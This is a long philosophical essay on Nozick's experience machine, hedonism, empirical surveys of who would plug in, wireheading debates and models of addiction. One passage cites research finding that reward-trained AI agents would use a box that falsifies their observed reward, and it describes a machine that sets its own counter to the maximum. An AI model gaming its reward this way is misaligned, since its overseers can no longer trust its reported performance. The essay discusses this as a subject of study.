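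Silverstein suggests that the judgment against the machine may concern something other than how good the life is for the person living it. A life in a tank is unattractive and leaves unused many of the abilities that seem central to being human. It might therefore have little aesthetic or perfectionist value but still be very good for the person living it. Nozick tried to remove moral concerns by letting everybody plug in, but no similar change to the story removes the aesthetic and perfectionist ones. Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would give him a better life, but Silverstein points out that he gave no argument for this. It is hard to see how anybody could settle the matter by introspection.

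Silverstein also tries to explain why our reactions to the machine would mislead us if hedonism were true. He accepts the familiar explanation that we come to want other things for their own sake because they have made us happy. He adds what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim only at happiness tend not to achieve it. We therefore learn from experience to care about other things more than about happiness, and we also learn that deception usually ends in suffering. The machine is a rare case in which pursuing happiness directly works and deception never hurts, so we should expect our learned reactions to be wrong about it.

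This is a good reason to trust the judgment less. But we also learned to value pleasure in a world where it mostly came with food, company and success. If the machine is too strange for us to judge the value of reality, a device that produces pleasure without any of those things may also be too strange for us to judge the value of pleasure.

Silverstein then makes a stronger claim, that since all our desires ultimately come from happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he has to assume people are only ever motivated by pleasure, which their refusal to enter the machine seems to disprove. The objection isn't quite fair, because Silverstein says that past happiness shaped our desires, not that we now desire only happiness. A different weakness in his inference is that natural selection also shaped our desires,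 by favouring those that led to more descendants, yet nobody concludes that having descendants is the only thing good for us.

Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment became better hunters, which brought them more food and higher status. Bramble asks how wanting such things would make us judge that they are good for people in general. He also offers himself as a counterexample, since he is a hedonist who doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake but still finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best. He could be wrong about his own desires, but if he is right, the explanation can't cover everyone.

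Other hedonists reject the second claim in Bramble's argument and say that hedonism doesn't recommend the machine. It wouldn't under Feldman's rule that pleasure in something false counts for less, but as Berkovski argued, someone who accepts that rule is no longer a hedonist. Some also suggest that plugging in might kill you, because the machine has to erase your memory of choosing it and a different consciousness might take your place. Bramble answers that if somebody plugged you in while you slept, the machine would have no such memory to erase, but being plugged in still wouldn't seem best for you.

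Or perhaps the machine can't provide some pleasures. Bramble thinks that the full pleasures of love and friendship may require subtleties of speech, expression and gesture that only a conscious companion could provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this ignores the thought experiment's stipulation that the machine can provide any experience. Bramble admits that even if he is right, the missing pleasures would have to be so valuable that all the others in the machine couldn't make up for them.

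In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp argues that the machine distracts us from the real question. He imagines a more advanced one that connects many people to a single virtual world, where they make their own choices and have relationships with each other. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro takes the same planning, skill and risk as climbing the real one. Friendship and achievement don't seem to be missing, so if hedonism is wrong, it is because it leaves out goods like these, whether they occur in a real world or a virtual one.

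Nozick considered a shared tank in 1989 and found it less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable. Crisp is probably right that much of what repels people about the original machine is the loneliness and deception. But to test whether knowledge matters, he recommends comparing two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal, and that comparison also has the freebie problem.

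### Desires, experiences and contact with reality

Many philosophers who reject hedonism because of the machine accept a desire theory instead. They say that plugging in is bad for us because most of us want real friends and real achievements. Bramble thinks the machine is also a problem for this view. A few people would gladly plug in and have no desire for contact with reality. A desire theory implies that the machine is best for them, but Bramble says we tend to think they are making a mistake. A desire theorist can deny that they are, which is quite plausible for someone who understands exactly what the machine does and still wants it.

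Changing people's desires is a problem for desire theories here too, as it was with Crisp's angel. If an engineer removes all of a woman's desires for things the machine can't provide and then plugs her in, she has lost nothing by the standard of her later desires. A desire theorist could count her earlier desires too, but would then have to explain why they should outweigh the desires she has for the rest of her life.

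Kraut rejects hedonism but denies that Nozick's machine leaves out anything of great importance. He defends experientialism, the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one part of what makes an experience good. If you went to hear a famous orchestra and somebody gave you the pleasure of the concert without the sound, you would be disappointed. But if a machine let you hear Bach's music for solo violin as clearly as in a perfect hall, Kraut thinks the lack of a violinist would not make you worse off.

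Kraut extends the point to novels. A machine might give you only a dreamlike impression of reading a book, which would be worth very little. Or it might put every word into your mind, so that you followed the plot, wondered about the characters and disagreed with the author. He sees little difference between this and a life devoted to reading fiction, which also takes place mostly in the head and concerns people who never existed. Kraut argues that if Nozick's objection counts against the machine, it also counts against that life.

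The comparison leaves out the fact that readers of *Madame Bovary* know Emma Bovary isn't real, and would be upset to learn that their own spouses weren't real either. Readers are also in contact with something real, a book that Flaubert wrote and other people have read. But Kraut's examples show that at least some good experiences lose little or nothing in the machine.

Kraut's more general argument starts from Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through their whole life. Kraut takes this to suggest that the value of virtue lies in what it is like to live virtuously. But Aristotle's remark may show only that virtue has no value for someone without experiences, which is compatible with Parfit's suggestion that a good life needs both pleasure and something worth taking pleasure in.

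People can also care about reality without thinking that it is good for them. Suppose a woman trying to find out how her grandfather died in a war is offered a pill that would make her believe a false account more comforting than the truth. She could refuse just because she wants to know what happened, even if she doesn't expect the truth to please her, help anyone else or improve her life. A hedonist might say that she is giving up some well-being, and she could agree without changing her mind.

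People aren't obliged to have this concern, and someone who prefers the comforting story isn't necessarily making a mistake. But a person who has the concern doesn't need a theory of well-being to justify it.

### What refusing the machine implies about trade-offs

The argument that easily obtained pleasure outweighs other values applies to an agent that maximises value by its own measure, which can include things that do the agent no good. Silverstein's suggestion that the machine lacks some other kind of value therefore helps a defender of that argument much less than it helps a hedonist. An agent that cares about beauty or human excellence for its own sake still loses something by plugging in. So a refusal that doesn't come from fear or bias is good evidence that the agent has a terminal value besides its own experience, even if it is poor evidence about well-being.

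It is much weaker evidence of how large that value is. Suppose we replace mathematics with contact with reality in the earlier comparison of three agents, and an ordinary life contains 100 units each of pleasure and contact with reality. All three agents refuse a machine that offers 300 units of pleasure and no contact. At 500 units, the agent with an elasticity of 2 accepts, while the other two still refuse. Nozick's question can't distinguish these agents unless we keep raising the offer, and a machine can fit only a limited amount of pleasure into one human life.

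Nozick came close to conceding that enough happiness could outweigh at least one other value. He thought most people would prefer a life in which happiness rises to one in which it falls, even if the second contained slightly more happiness overall. But he added that the choice might be different if the second contained vastly more. He didn't say whether vastly more happiness could also outweigh contact with reality. When he asked whether happiness might still be most of what matters, he could say only that it played a small role in his own reflections. That is weak evidence, because people may rarely think about something that matters a great deal to them.

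Kraut suggests that even if some goods aren't experiences, it might be that no amount of them is better than a sufficient amount of good experience. Good experience would then be weakly superior to contact with reality, and experientialism would be close enough to the truth for practical purposes. He offers this as a fallback position and doesn't argue for it, but refusing Nozick's machine doesn't rule it out.

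The machine also offers an all-or-nothing choice. Nozick accepted that its pleasures might be fine in limited doses, and someone who refused to spend a lifetime in it might happily spend every evening there. A maximiser has to decide what share of its resources to devote to pleasure, and refusing to devote all of them leaves open whether the best share is 1 per cent or 99.

An agent can even refuse the experience machine because it wants as much pleasure as possible to exist. Wei Dai's alien, which wants above all to fill the universe with orgasmium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), would refuse because it would only seem to succeed inside the machine. It would gladly use Nozick's result machine, which would actually produce the orgasmium. Refusing the experience machine shows that someone cares about more than their own experiences, but they could also care about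 other people's pleasure or about orgasmium.

Accepting the machine wouldn't prove much about cheap pleasure either, because Nozick offers a simulated life rather than just a sensation. The researcher Inglis asked people about a future in which everybody is attached to a machine that produces a constant heroin-like high but no virtual world, and only about 5 per cent thought it a good future to aim for. People who would plug into Nozick's machine may want it for the music, conversation and mountains, which a device that produced only pleasure would leave out.

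## What people choose when offered the experience machine

Nozick predicted that people would refuse his machine, and for more than thirty years philosophers mostly accepted this without testing it. Since 2010, researchers have asked hundreds of people, many of them students or paid online respondents. Most refuse the machine as Nozick described it, but that majority shrinks or disappears when researchers change who is choosing, whether that person starts inside the machine or in reality, or what they would leave behind.

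### Nozick's version and the reasons for refusing

In August 2012, the philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports that 66 of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. The two groups didn't differ significantly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the story and found a smaller majority for reality, 71 per cent.

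The students in Weijers's survey also explained their answers. About a third of those who refused showed what philosophers call imaginative resistance. They rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the supposedly perfect machine might fail. Another 10 per cent showed signs of an overactive imagination, such as finding the machine scary or unnatural. Some cited responsibilities to others, although Nozick had said that everybody else could plug in too. Nine per cent gave reasons a hedonist could accept, for example that coming out every two years would be depressing.

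Not all of these are mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick himself objected to living in an artificial world, so it seems unfair to dismiss a student who finds the machine unnatural.

*Deconstructive Replication* (Weijers and Unger, 2017) counts at least 39 per cent of the answers to Nozick's story as affected by imaginative resistance, overactive imagination or reasonable worries that have nothing to do with the value of reality. If 39 per cent of the students gave such answers and all of them refused, removing them would leave 35 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 73 per cent would still refuse. If the students gave their real reasons, then fear of malfunction and concern for relatives don't explain the majority by themselves. But people often react by intuition and think of a reason afterwards, so the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Weijers and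 Unger recommend using them as clues, then changing the story to see whether the answers change.

### People who are already in the machine

In the best-known variation, people start inside the machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation. In the passage quoted in McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), the people running the machine apologise for a mistake: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The student can either go back to real life or stay and forget the conversation.

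Different groups of students received different descriptions of the real life they would return to if they left the machine. Vlad's *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* reports that 87 per cent chose to stay when they would return to a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they would return as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. With no description, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent when the story added that real life was "not at all like" the life they knew.

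De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because of status quo bias. If they cared most about reality, far more of them should have wanted to leave. But each group had only about 24 students. The results differed by one student between the group whose real life was not described and the group told it was in Monaco, and the extra sentence about an unfamiliar life changed about three answers. Only the prison result differs clearly from the others.

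The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed case, compared with 84 per cent in the original. But the 13 per cent represents three of the 24 students who were told that their real life was in prison, and someone can value reality a great deal without wanting to spend it in a cell. In the group given no description of their real life, 54 per cent chose reality. The drop from 84 to 54 per cent is still large enough to suggest that the starting point matters.

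However, the reversal makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, the unbiased figure should be about halfway between the two results, with 69 per cent choosing reality. That estimate is crude, since the two surveys used different students and different stories. But about half of De Brigard's students were willing, despite the bias, to leave everything they knew for a real life they had heard nothing about. This is hard to reconcile with the title of a more recent chapter, De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. The chapter suggests that risk aversion may also influence people's choices, but risk aversion should have kept even more students in the machine.

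The reversed story also offers less pleasure than Nozick's. The life students would keep is the one they already had, with its ordinary boredom and disappointment. They hear that past unpleasantness was preparation for greater pleasure, but not how much greater, so they are mostly choosing between a familiar life and a real one.

Basil Smith criticised these experiments in 2011. He thought that preferring the familiar life could be rational, because anyone who leaves the machine loses their friends and home and has to start again. When he surveyed a broader group of people in two countries and stressed that they would have to start again, 71 per cent chose to stay. He also tried a version in which reality would contain a copy of everyone and everything they knew. Weijers accepts that Smith's results show these losses may make people seem more biased than they are, but still thinks bias had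 some influence.

Much depends on whether attachment to simulated friends makes sense. A woman who refuses to exchange her real husband for an equally charming stranger isn't showing a bias. If her husband turns out to be a program that feels nothing, she may still not want to leave him, but she would be loyal to somebody who never existed. Anyone who thinks that loyalty is reasonable already doubts that reality matters very much.

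### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He first wrote a version with fewer distractions, then asked students to choose for a stranger. In the last version, the stranger, Boris, has been switched between reality and a machine without knowing it, and has spent half his life in each. He must now settle in one permanently. Neither life will be like the student's own, and Boris won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore any effects on his family and society, assume the machine works perfectly, and say what would be best for Boris.

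Of the 77 students who answered this version, 55 per cent chose the machine for Boris, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, estimates that removing distractions added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12 and neutralising the status quo added 12. These estimates are approximate, as they add up to slightly more than the difference between the two results. In an earlier run in 2011, which tested only the effect of neutralising the status quo, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine when Boris had already divided his life between it and reality, and 48 per cent of 93 chose it when he hadn't.

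Weijers concludes that the divided-life version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. But the story changes more than which life is the status quo. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality, so the students had reason to think that his real life was unusually bad. Some of the last 12 points may come from this rather than from removing status quo bias.

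Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made real life and life in the machine equally happy for a character called Boris. He has had half of his best experiences in each, will live equally long in either and knows that the machine won't make him happier. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 73 (90 per cent) chose real life for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

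The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study seriously flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Cosker-Rowland had anticipated a similar complaint, replying that people with no preference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. This is a good answer to the worry about the missing option, but it doesn't solve the freebie problem, because Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality.

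Status quo bias can't easily explain the 90 per cent, since both lives are new to Boris and he has spent equal time in each. So the bias found in other versions doesn't discredit the judgment that reality is worth having, though it does mean we can't infer from Nozick's large majority that reality is worth giving up a great deal of pleasure for.

### Friends and relatives

People considering the experience machine may still take their families into account when told to ignore them. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) describes a survey in which 140 Americans considered a machine that serves one person, who meets no real people inside but experiences enhanced versions of their favourite ones. Life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, with no illness or disability, and respondents had to imagine having tried it. They were asked to ignore the effects on others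 and say what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent chose the machine. A second group of 101 people was asked to suppose that all their relatives, friends and dependents had already entered separate machines and would have no further contact with them, whatever they chose. In this group, 68 per cent chose the machine.

Changing the story so that people have no duties to others works better than telling them to ignore those duties. When the story removed existing relationships, the share staying out of the machine fell from 58 to 32 per cent, which suggests that much of what looks like attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. Weijers goes further and infers from this drop that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the survey only counts people's choices, and a small loss in the value of reality could change many of them if many people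 were nearly undecided.

The second story also makes real life lonelier and therefore less pleasant. If everyone you trust has chosen the machine, you might reasonably conclude that life there is good. Either effect could lead more people to accept the machine without valuing reality any less. Still, nearly a third declined it even when they had nobody left to stay for.

### A pill instead of a tank

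Hindriks and Douven compared the experience machine with an experience pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance was 29 per cent for the machine and 53 per cent for the pill. Swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank with electrodes in your head, so fear of strange technology may explain some of the difference.

But the pill also differs from the machine in that it changes how a person feels without changing what they perceive, so they can go on seeing their friends and doing their work. They lose the fit between their feelings and their circumstances, and might feel delighted at a funeral. A pluralist who values friendship and knowledge could accept this pill, as they could accept Pearce's higher set point, without thinking that pleasure outweighs either. The 47 per cent who refused it can't have done so to avoid living in a simulation. They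 may dislike drugs, doubt that it would work as promised or care about having appropriate feelings.

### Whether philosophers answer better

A defender of Nozick can say that inconsistent answers show only that untrained people are bad at thought experiments. Philosophers have practice in keeping to the terms of a story, so perhaps we should trust their judgment instead. Löhr (2019) tested this "expertise defence" in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* by presenting several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and to people without philosophical training.

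The philosophers' answers were also inconsistent, though only slightly less so than the laypeople's. Among people who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople showed imaginative resistance or an overactive imagination. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", which is admirable but doesn't answer the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers may also be biased because textbooks have long taught them to refuse the machine.

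Some of the apparent inconsistency may be reasonable, though. Löhr notes that some people reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Someone can refuse the machine for the sake of other things they care about and still think it is best for the stranger. The two answers conflict only if both questions are about what is best for the person entering. Researchers can't distinguish such a person from someone who is confused if they ask "would you?" in one version of a survey and "what is best for him?" in another.

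### How much pleasure was on offer

The table gives the share of people who chose the machine or the pill, and how pleasant each would have been compared with the alternative.

| Study and respondents | Option offered | Pleasure compared with the alternative | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine or go to prison | Far more | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay or return to an undescribed life | Not stated | 46% |
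| De Brigard, students | Stay or return to an unfamiliar life | Not stated | 59% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay or be a rich artist in Monaco | Probably less | 50% |
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's machine for oneself | More | 16% |
| Weijers, 77 students | Machine for Boris | Vastly more | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland, 81 online workers | Machine for Boris | Equal | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine for oneself | More | 29% |
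| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | More | 53% |
| Weijers, 140 online workers | One-person machine for oneself | Vastly more | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 online workers | The same, with family and friends in other machines | Vastly more | 68% |
| Inglis | A constant high for everyone | Far more | 5% |

Only Inglis offered bare pleasure, in the form of a constant heroin-like high, and her result is hard to compare with the rest. She asked people at a Chinese university about everybody's future, so her question invites a moral judgment about humanity as well as a judgment about what is good for the person in the machine. The comparison with heroin may also have put people off, and some may have thought constant pleasure would be boring. The 5 per cent figure doesn't show how many people would choose such a pleasure for themselves, or for an hour a day. The pill came closer to a direct supply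 of pleasure than the other studies, which all offered a simulated life, but it left the rest of life in place.

None of these studies asked the same people about several amounts of pleasure, as a test of outweighing would require. The closest substitute is a comparison between the two versions of Boris's story. Only 10 per cent of people choose the machine when it offers him no extra pleasure, compared with 55 per cent when it offers vastly more. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 45 per cent of people would prefer reality at equal pleasure but give it up for vastly more. However, one group consisted of students and the other of online workers, and the wording differed in several places. "Vastly more" is also too vague to put into a formula.

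Cosker-Rowland suggests that many people hold a view called Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. On this view, reality is good for us but pleasure is better, so a very pleasant simulated life beats a much less pleasant real one. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. But a prisoner loses freedom, privacy and the company of friends as well as pleasure, so a pluralist who gives pleasure fairly little weight would expect the same difference.

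The survey of 140 Americans provides weaker evidence of a trade-off. People who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as we would expect if people with less pleasure to lose were more willing to give up reality. But Weijers warns that he tested many characteristics without correcting for their number, which makes chance findings likely. The link with depression was not statistically significant in the second group.

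A better survey would keep Boris's story the same and increase the machine's advantage in steps, from slightly more pleasant to twice and then a hundred times as pleasant, until each respondent switched or had refused every offer. Repeating the survey with a bare sensation instead of a simulated life would show how much of the machine's appeal comes from the pleasure.

It would also help to ask people how many hours a week they would use a machine they could leave whenever they liked, which is closer to a maximiser's problem than Nozick's all-or-nothing offer. Vlad expects that many more people would accept such a machine if they could try it for an hour or two, and that some would gradually neglect their friends and spend more and more time in it. If Vlad is right, people's survey answers would be too low, because they would be predicting their behaviour before the machine had begun to change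 it.

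## Whether reason requires an agent to choose the cheap value

Few of the people Inglis asked wanted a future of constant pleasure. But people can choose badly, and someone who seems to have many values might be wrong to turn down cheap pleasure. She might want only pleasant feelings without realising it, and pursue friends and knowledge as indirect ways of getting them. Or she might really want several things and misjudge what would serve them best. Whether she is making the second mistake depends on how many resources each value takes and on how her values combine. The first mistake would be more serious, because she would have no other values to combine with pleasure.

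### Minds trained by reward

In June 2011, a LessWrong user called muflax asked why anybody should refuse to wirehead. The device muflax imagined would stimulate the brain's whole reward system, like a vastly improved heroin. It would supply every enjoyable feeling, including the feeling of having got what you wanted, so a wirehead would never long for anything else.

The argument for using the wire starts from how brains learn. We repeat what feels rewarding and drop what doesn't, so a mind built this way should take the reward directly if it can. If muflax wanted something and then didn't enjoy getting it, muflax would conclude that the prediction of enjoyment had been wrong, not that the thing had value for its own sake. Another participant argued, as in XiXiDu's thread, that anyone who measures utility in pleasant sensations should choose the wire, but nobody in the debate showed that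 people measure utility this way.

One reply described a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It predicts how many paperclips would exist after each action open to it, then takes the action with the highest number. It could alter its own memory so that it believes a trillion trillion paperclips exist. But it evaluates this action before the alteration, using its present model of the world. That model predicts that the change would create no paperclips, so the action scores badly.

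muflax answered that this depends on the machine's design. A simpler machine might work like a thermostat and do whatever makes an internal counter rise. It would happily set the counter to the maximum. Evolution may have given us the simpler design, muflax suggested, because it worked well enough until we understood neuroscience.

Tomasik (2014) suggests that whether an agent wireheads depends on which values it uses to judge its actions. If it uses the values it will have afterwards, it can rewrite them so that they are fully satisfied. If it uses its present values, it will see that the rewriting would stop it from pursuing them. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes how Ring and Orseau showed that agents trained by reward will choose to use a box that falsifies the reward they observe. In a survey from the same year, Yampolskiy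 concluded that wireheading in highly capable, self-improving optimisers was still an unsolved problem. The paperclip maximiser therefore shows that an agent can maximise perfectly without wanting to wirehead, but not that people are agents of that kind.

muflax also noticed that a paperclip maximiser would be as indifferent to an offer of bliss as to an offer of staples, whereas people find wireheading tempting, repellent or both. The obvious explanation is that people want pleasure and other things too. Tomasik represents a parent's utility as the parent's own happiness plus half the happiness of each child. If a parent and two children each have a happiness of 10, the total is 20. A machine that raised the parent's happiness to 18 while the neglected children fell to zero would lower the total to 18, so the parent would be tempted but refuse. At 30, the parent would plug in. Tomasik says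 people refuse experience machines because plugging in would lower their total utility, but with a sum like this, that is true only if the machine isn't too pleasant.

muflax's argument about learning runs together two claims about reward. Suppose a woman visits a sick neighbour. She may want him to be comfortable, or she may want the warm feeling she gets from helping. If he recovers while she is away and she never hears about it, she gets what she wanted in the first case but not in the second. It may also be true that warm feelings trained her to help people, but that is a fact about how her desire arose, and it fits either case.

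Moore made a similar point about desire. The thought of a glass of wine may please us now and so make us want the wine, but then we want the wine, not the pleasure.

A user in another LessWrong thread made the mistake and then noticed it. The user imagined a program that scores each possible action and picks the highest. The part that picks seems to have only one goal, a high score, which a dummy action that always scored the maximum would meet just as well. But another part assigns the scores, using criteria that the dummy action doesn't meet. The user couldn't say which part represented the program's real values, and stopped endorsing wireheading until the question was clearer.

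muflax was suspicious of the whole idea of valuing something beyond one's feelings, and compared it to claiming to feel the presence of the Holy Ghost. In reply, one commenter copied out the original post with torture in place of wireheading. The parody asks for a reason not to seek as much pain as possible, and "because it hurts" is no more of an explanation than "because I care about my neighbour". A hedonist can still appeal to Rawlette's claim that we observe pleasure's goodness directly, but that claim doesn't follow from the way brains learn.

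### Whether people already seek only pleasure

Psychological hedonism is the claim that everyone ultimately wants only to feel pleasure and avoid pain. If it is true, anyone who refuses the most effective source of pleasure is mistaken about how to get what they want.

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Luke Muehlhauser argues that people don't desire only pleasure. He asks people to imagine a machine that would give them the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life. Its makers would then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light, so that nobody could interfere. Most people say they would refuse the offer. Muehlhauser accepts that such intuitions can mislead us about our desires, so he adds evidence for Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking".

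Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons, but chocolate milk still tastes just as good to them. Drugs that block dopamine reduce people's "wanting" for amphetamine and cocaine without reducing the pleasure. Mice with extra dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more enjoyment when they get it. Researchers gave intensely salty doses to rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats' brains immediately showed signs of "wanting" the salt, although they had never enjoyed anything so salty.

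Muehlhauser concludes that we desire more than pleasure. His evidence refutes the idea that every urge is as strong as the pleasure it leads to, but psychological hedonism is a claim about what people aim at. Someone who lights a cigarette he won't enjoy may have wrongly expected to enjoy it, or may be acting from habit without aiming at anything. Even the rats are a doubtful counterexample, because animals short of salt enjoy it once they taste it, and they may be born expecting that pleasure.

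One of Muehlhauser's commenters objected that a proper device would stimulate "wanting" as well as "liking", but that would only make the user crave more. muflax's version, which also supplies the feeling of having what you want, is more attractive, but feeling that you have something isn't the same as having it. A father who wants his sick daughter to recover doesn't get what he wants if he feels that she has recovered but she is still ill.

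A choice of this sort tests psychological hedonism better than the brain experiments do. Suppose a father must choose between two outcomes. In the first, his daughter recovers, but he believes for the rest of his life that she died. In the second, she dies, but he believes that she is living happily abroad. Either way, he will forget having chosen. Psychological hedonism predicts that every father would choose the second outcome, so it is false if even one would save his daughter. Its defenders can say that a father who saves her does it for the relief he feels at that moment, but he would feel relieved only because he already wanted her to live, and a moment's relief is small compared with decades of grief.

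Another commenter predicted that the streets would be deserted if experience machines were easy to get, whatever people now say about them. That may be true, but giving in to a temptation doesn't show that a person wanted nothing else. The machine might also change what its users want.

### Approval afterwards

A wirehead would probably be glad to have chosen the wire. We often trust people who have tried something over those who haven't, but the wirehead's approval is weaker evidence, because any procedure that replaces a person's values can produce it. If a surgeon made a violinist care only about counting bricks, the violinist might be deeply grateful for a pile of bricks. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one commenter imagined people designing a utopia for dogs and removing the dogs' concern with rank. The dogs probably wouldn't complain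 afterwards, but another commenter warned that this doesn't mean they would have chosen the change.

Ordinary choices can change people's values too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes your core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Bykvist describes a woman thinking about parenthood who has to decide whether to rely on her present, career-driven preferences or the family-oriented ones she expects to develop. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. Their choice therefore produces the preference that later leads them to approve of it.

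In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) uses a harsher example. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the same problem in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may steer people towards a choice if they would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a government could pass this test by changing people's values. For example, it might steer a man who is happy without children into adopting a child, whom he would then love. A company that sold wires could pass the test even more easily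 by changing its customers' values.

On the standard theory of rational choice, people decide by the values they have when they choose. A woman whose present values count against the wire is then rational to refuse it, and her later gratitude matters only if she cares about it now. Pettigrew thinks later values should have some weight as well. In a simple case with two times, he would rate an option a by a weighted average:

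U(a) = α₁ · U₁(a) + α₂ · U₂(a).

U₁ is the person's current rating of the option's result, U₂ is the rating they would give that result once the option had changed them, and the weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the later person would prefer the result to the alternative. Pettigrew uses two menus to show why. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. Only the second menu gives you the dessert you would then prefer, but the first is clearly better.

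Pettigrew disregards the wirehead's approval but counts the wirehead's satisfaction. Suppose a woman now rates an ordinary life at 100 and a wirehead's life at 0. If she keeps her ordinary life, her ratings won't change, so that life averages 100 across her present and later selves. If she becomes a wirehead, she will rate that life at 1,000. With equal weight on both selves, the wirehead's life averages 500, which is higher than the ordinary life's 100. Its average is lower only if her later self gets less than a tenth of the weight.

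Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to future selves whose values are far from our present ones, and still less as those values become more extreme. This protects the woman from every possible device only if the weight falls fast enough to cancel out the rise in the rating. If the wirehead would rate her life at a million, the weight would have to be below one ten-thousandth. The two ratings must also be on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that Paul questions whether we can make such comparisons and objects to treating our future selves as other people.

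Some changes may be so large that the later person isn't the same one in the sense that matters to self-interest. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist, expecting to inherit a fortune, who tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The encyclopedia also describes an argument by Chan about Pascal's Wager, which recommends trying to believe in God for the sake of infinite happiness. If faith would turn the unbeliever into someone else, that happiness wouldn't benefit the unbeliever. Limitless bliss might likewise not benefit a woman who became a wirehead and forgot everyone she loved. But this wouldn't matter to a maximiser who wants pleasure to exist and doesn't care who has it.

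### Addiction with consistent preferences

People can also become heavy users of something without any change in their underlying preferences. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a model of this in 1988, in which a person's enjoyment today depends on what she consumes today and on a stock of past consumption. The stock builds up with use and fades with abstinence. If the addiction is harmful, a larger stock makes her worse off but increases how much she gains by using today. She foresees both effects and chooses the plan with the greatest total value, giving later years less weight than earlier ones.

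In a simplified version, suppose a year of using a pleasure device leaves a woman addicted the next year, and a year of abstinence frees her. Each year is worth the following to her:

| State at the start of the year | Uses the device | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Not addicted | 14 | 10 |
| Addicted | 9 | 2 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she lives for ever and gives each year 70 per cent of the weight of the year before. Using the device every year is then worth 35, and abstaining every year is worth 33.3, so she starts. Once she is addicted, carrying on is worth 30 and quitting for good is worth 25.3, so she carries on. By then she would rather not be addicted, but she foresaw this and thought the first year was worth it.

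If she counts each year at 85 per cent of the one before, never starting is worth 66.7 and starting is worth 65, so she abstains. But if somebody accidentally got her addicted, she would carry on, because that is worth 60 and quitting is worth 58.7. Whether she uses the device for life or never uses it therefore depends only on whether she has been addicted. At 90 per cent, she would quit even if she were addicted.

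Becker and Murphy assume that people know how the addiction will affect them, which is a strong assumption about a device that produces feelings nobody has had before. They also assume that people discount later years at a constant rate, so that they keep agreeing with their earlier plans. Such a person has no reason to limit her own access to the device. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged her family to limit hers, so the model doesn't seem to fit her.

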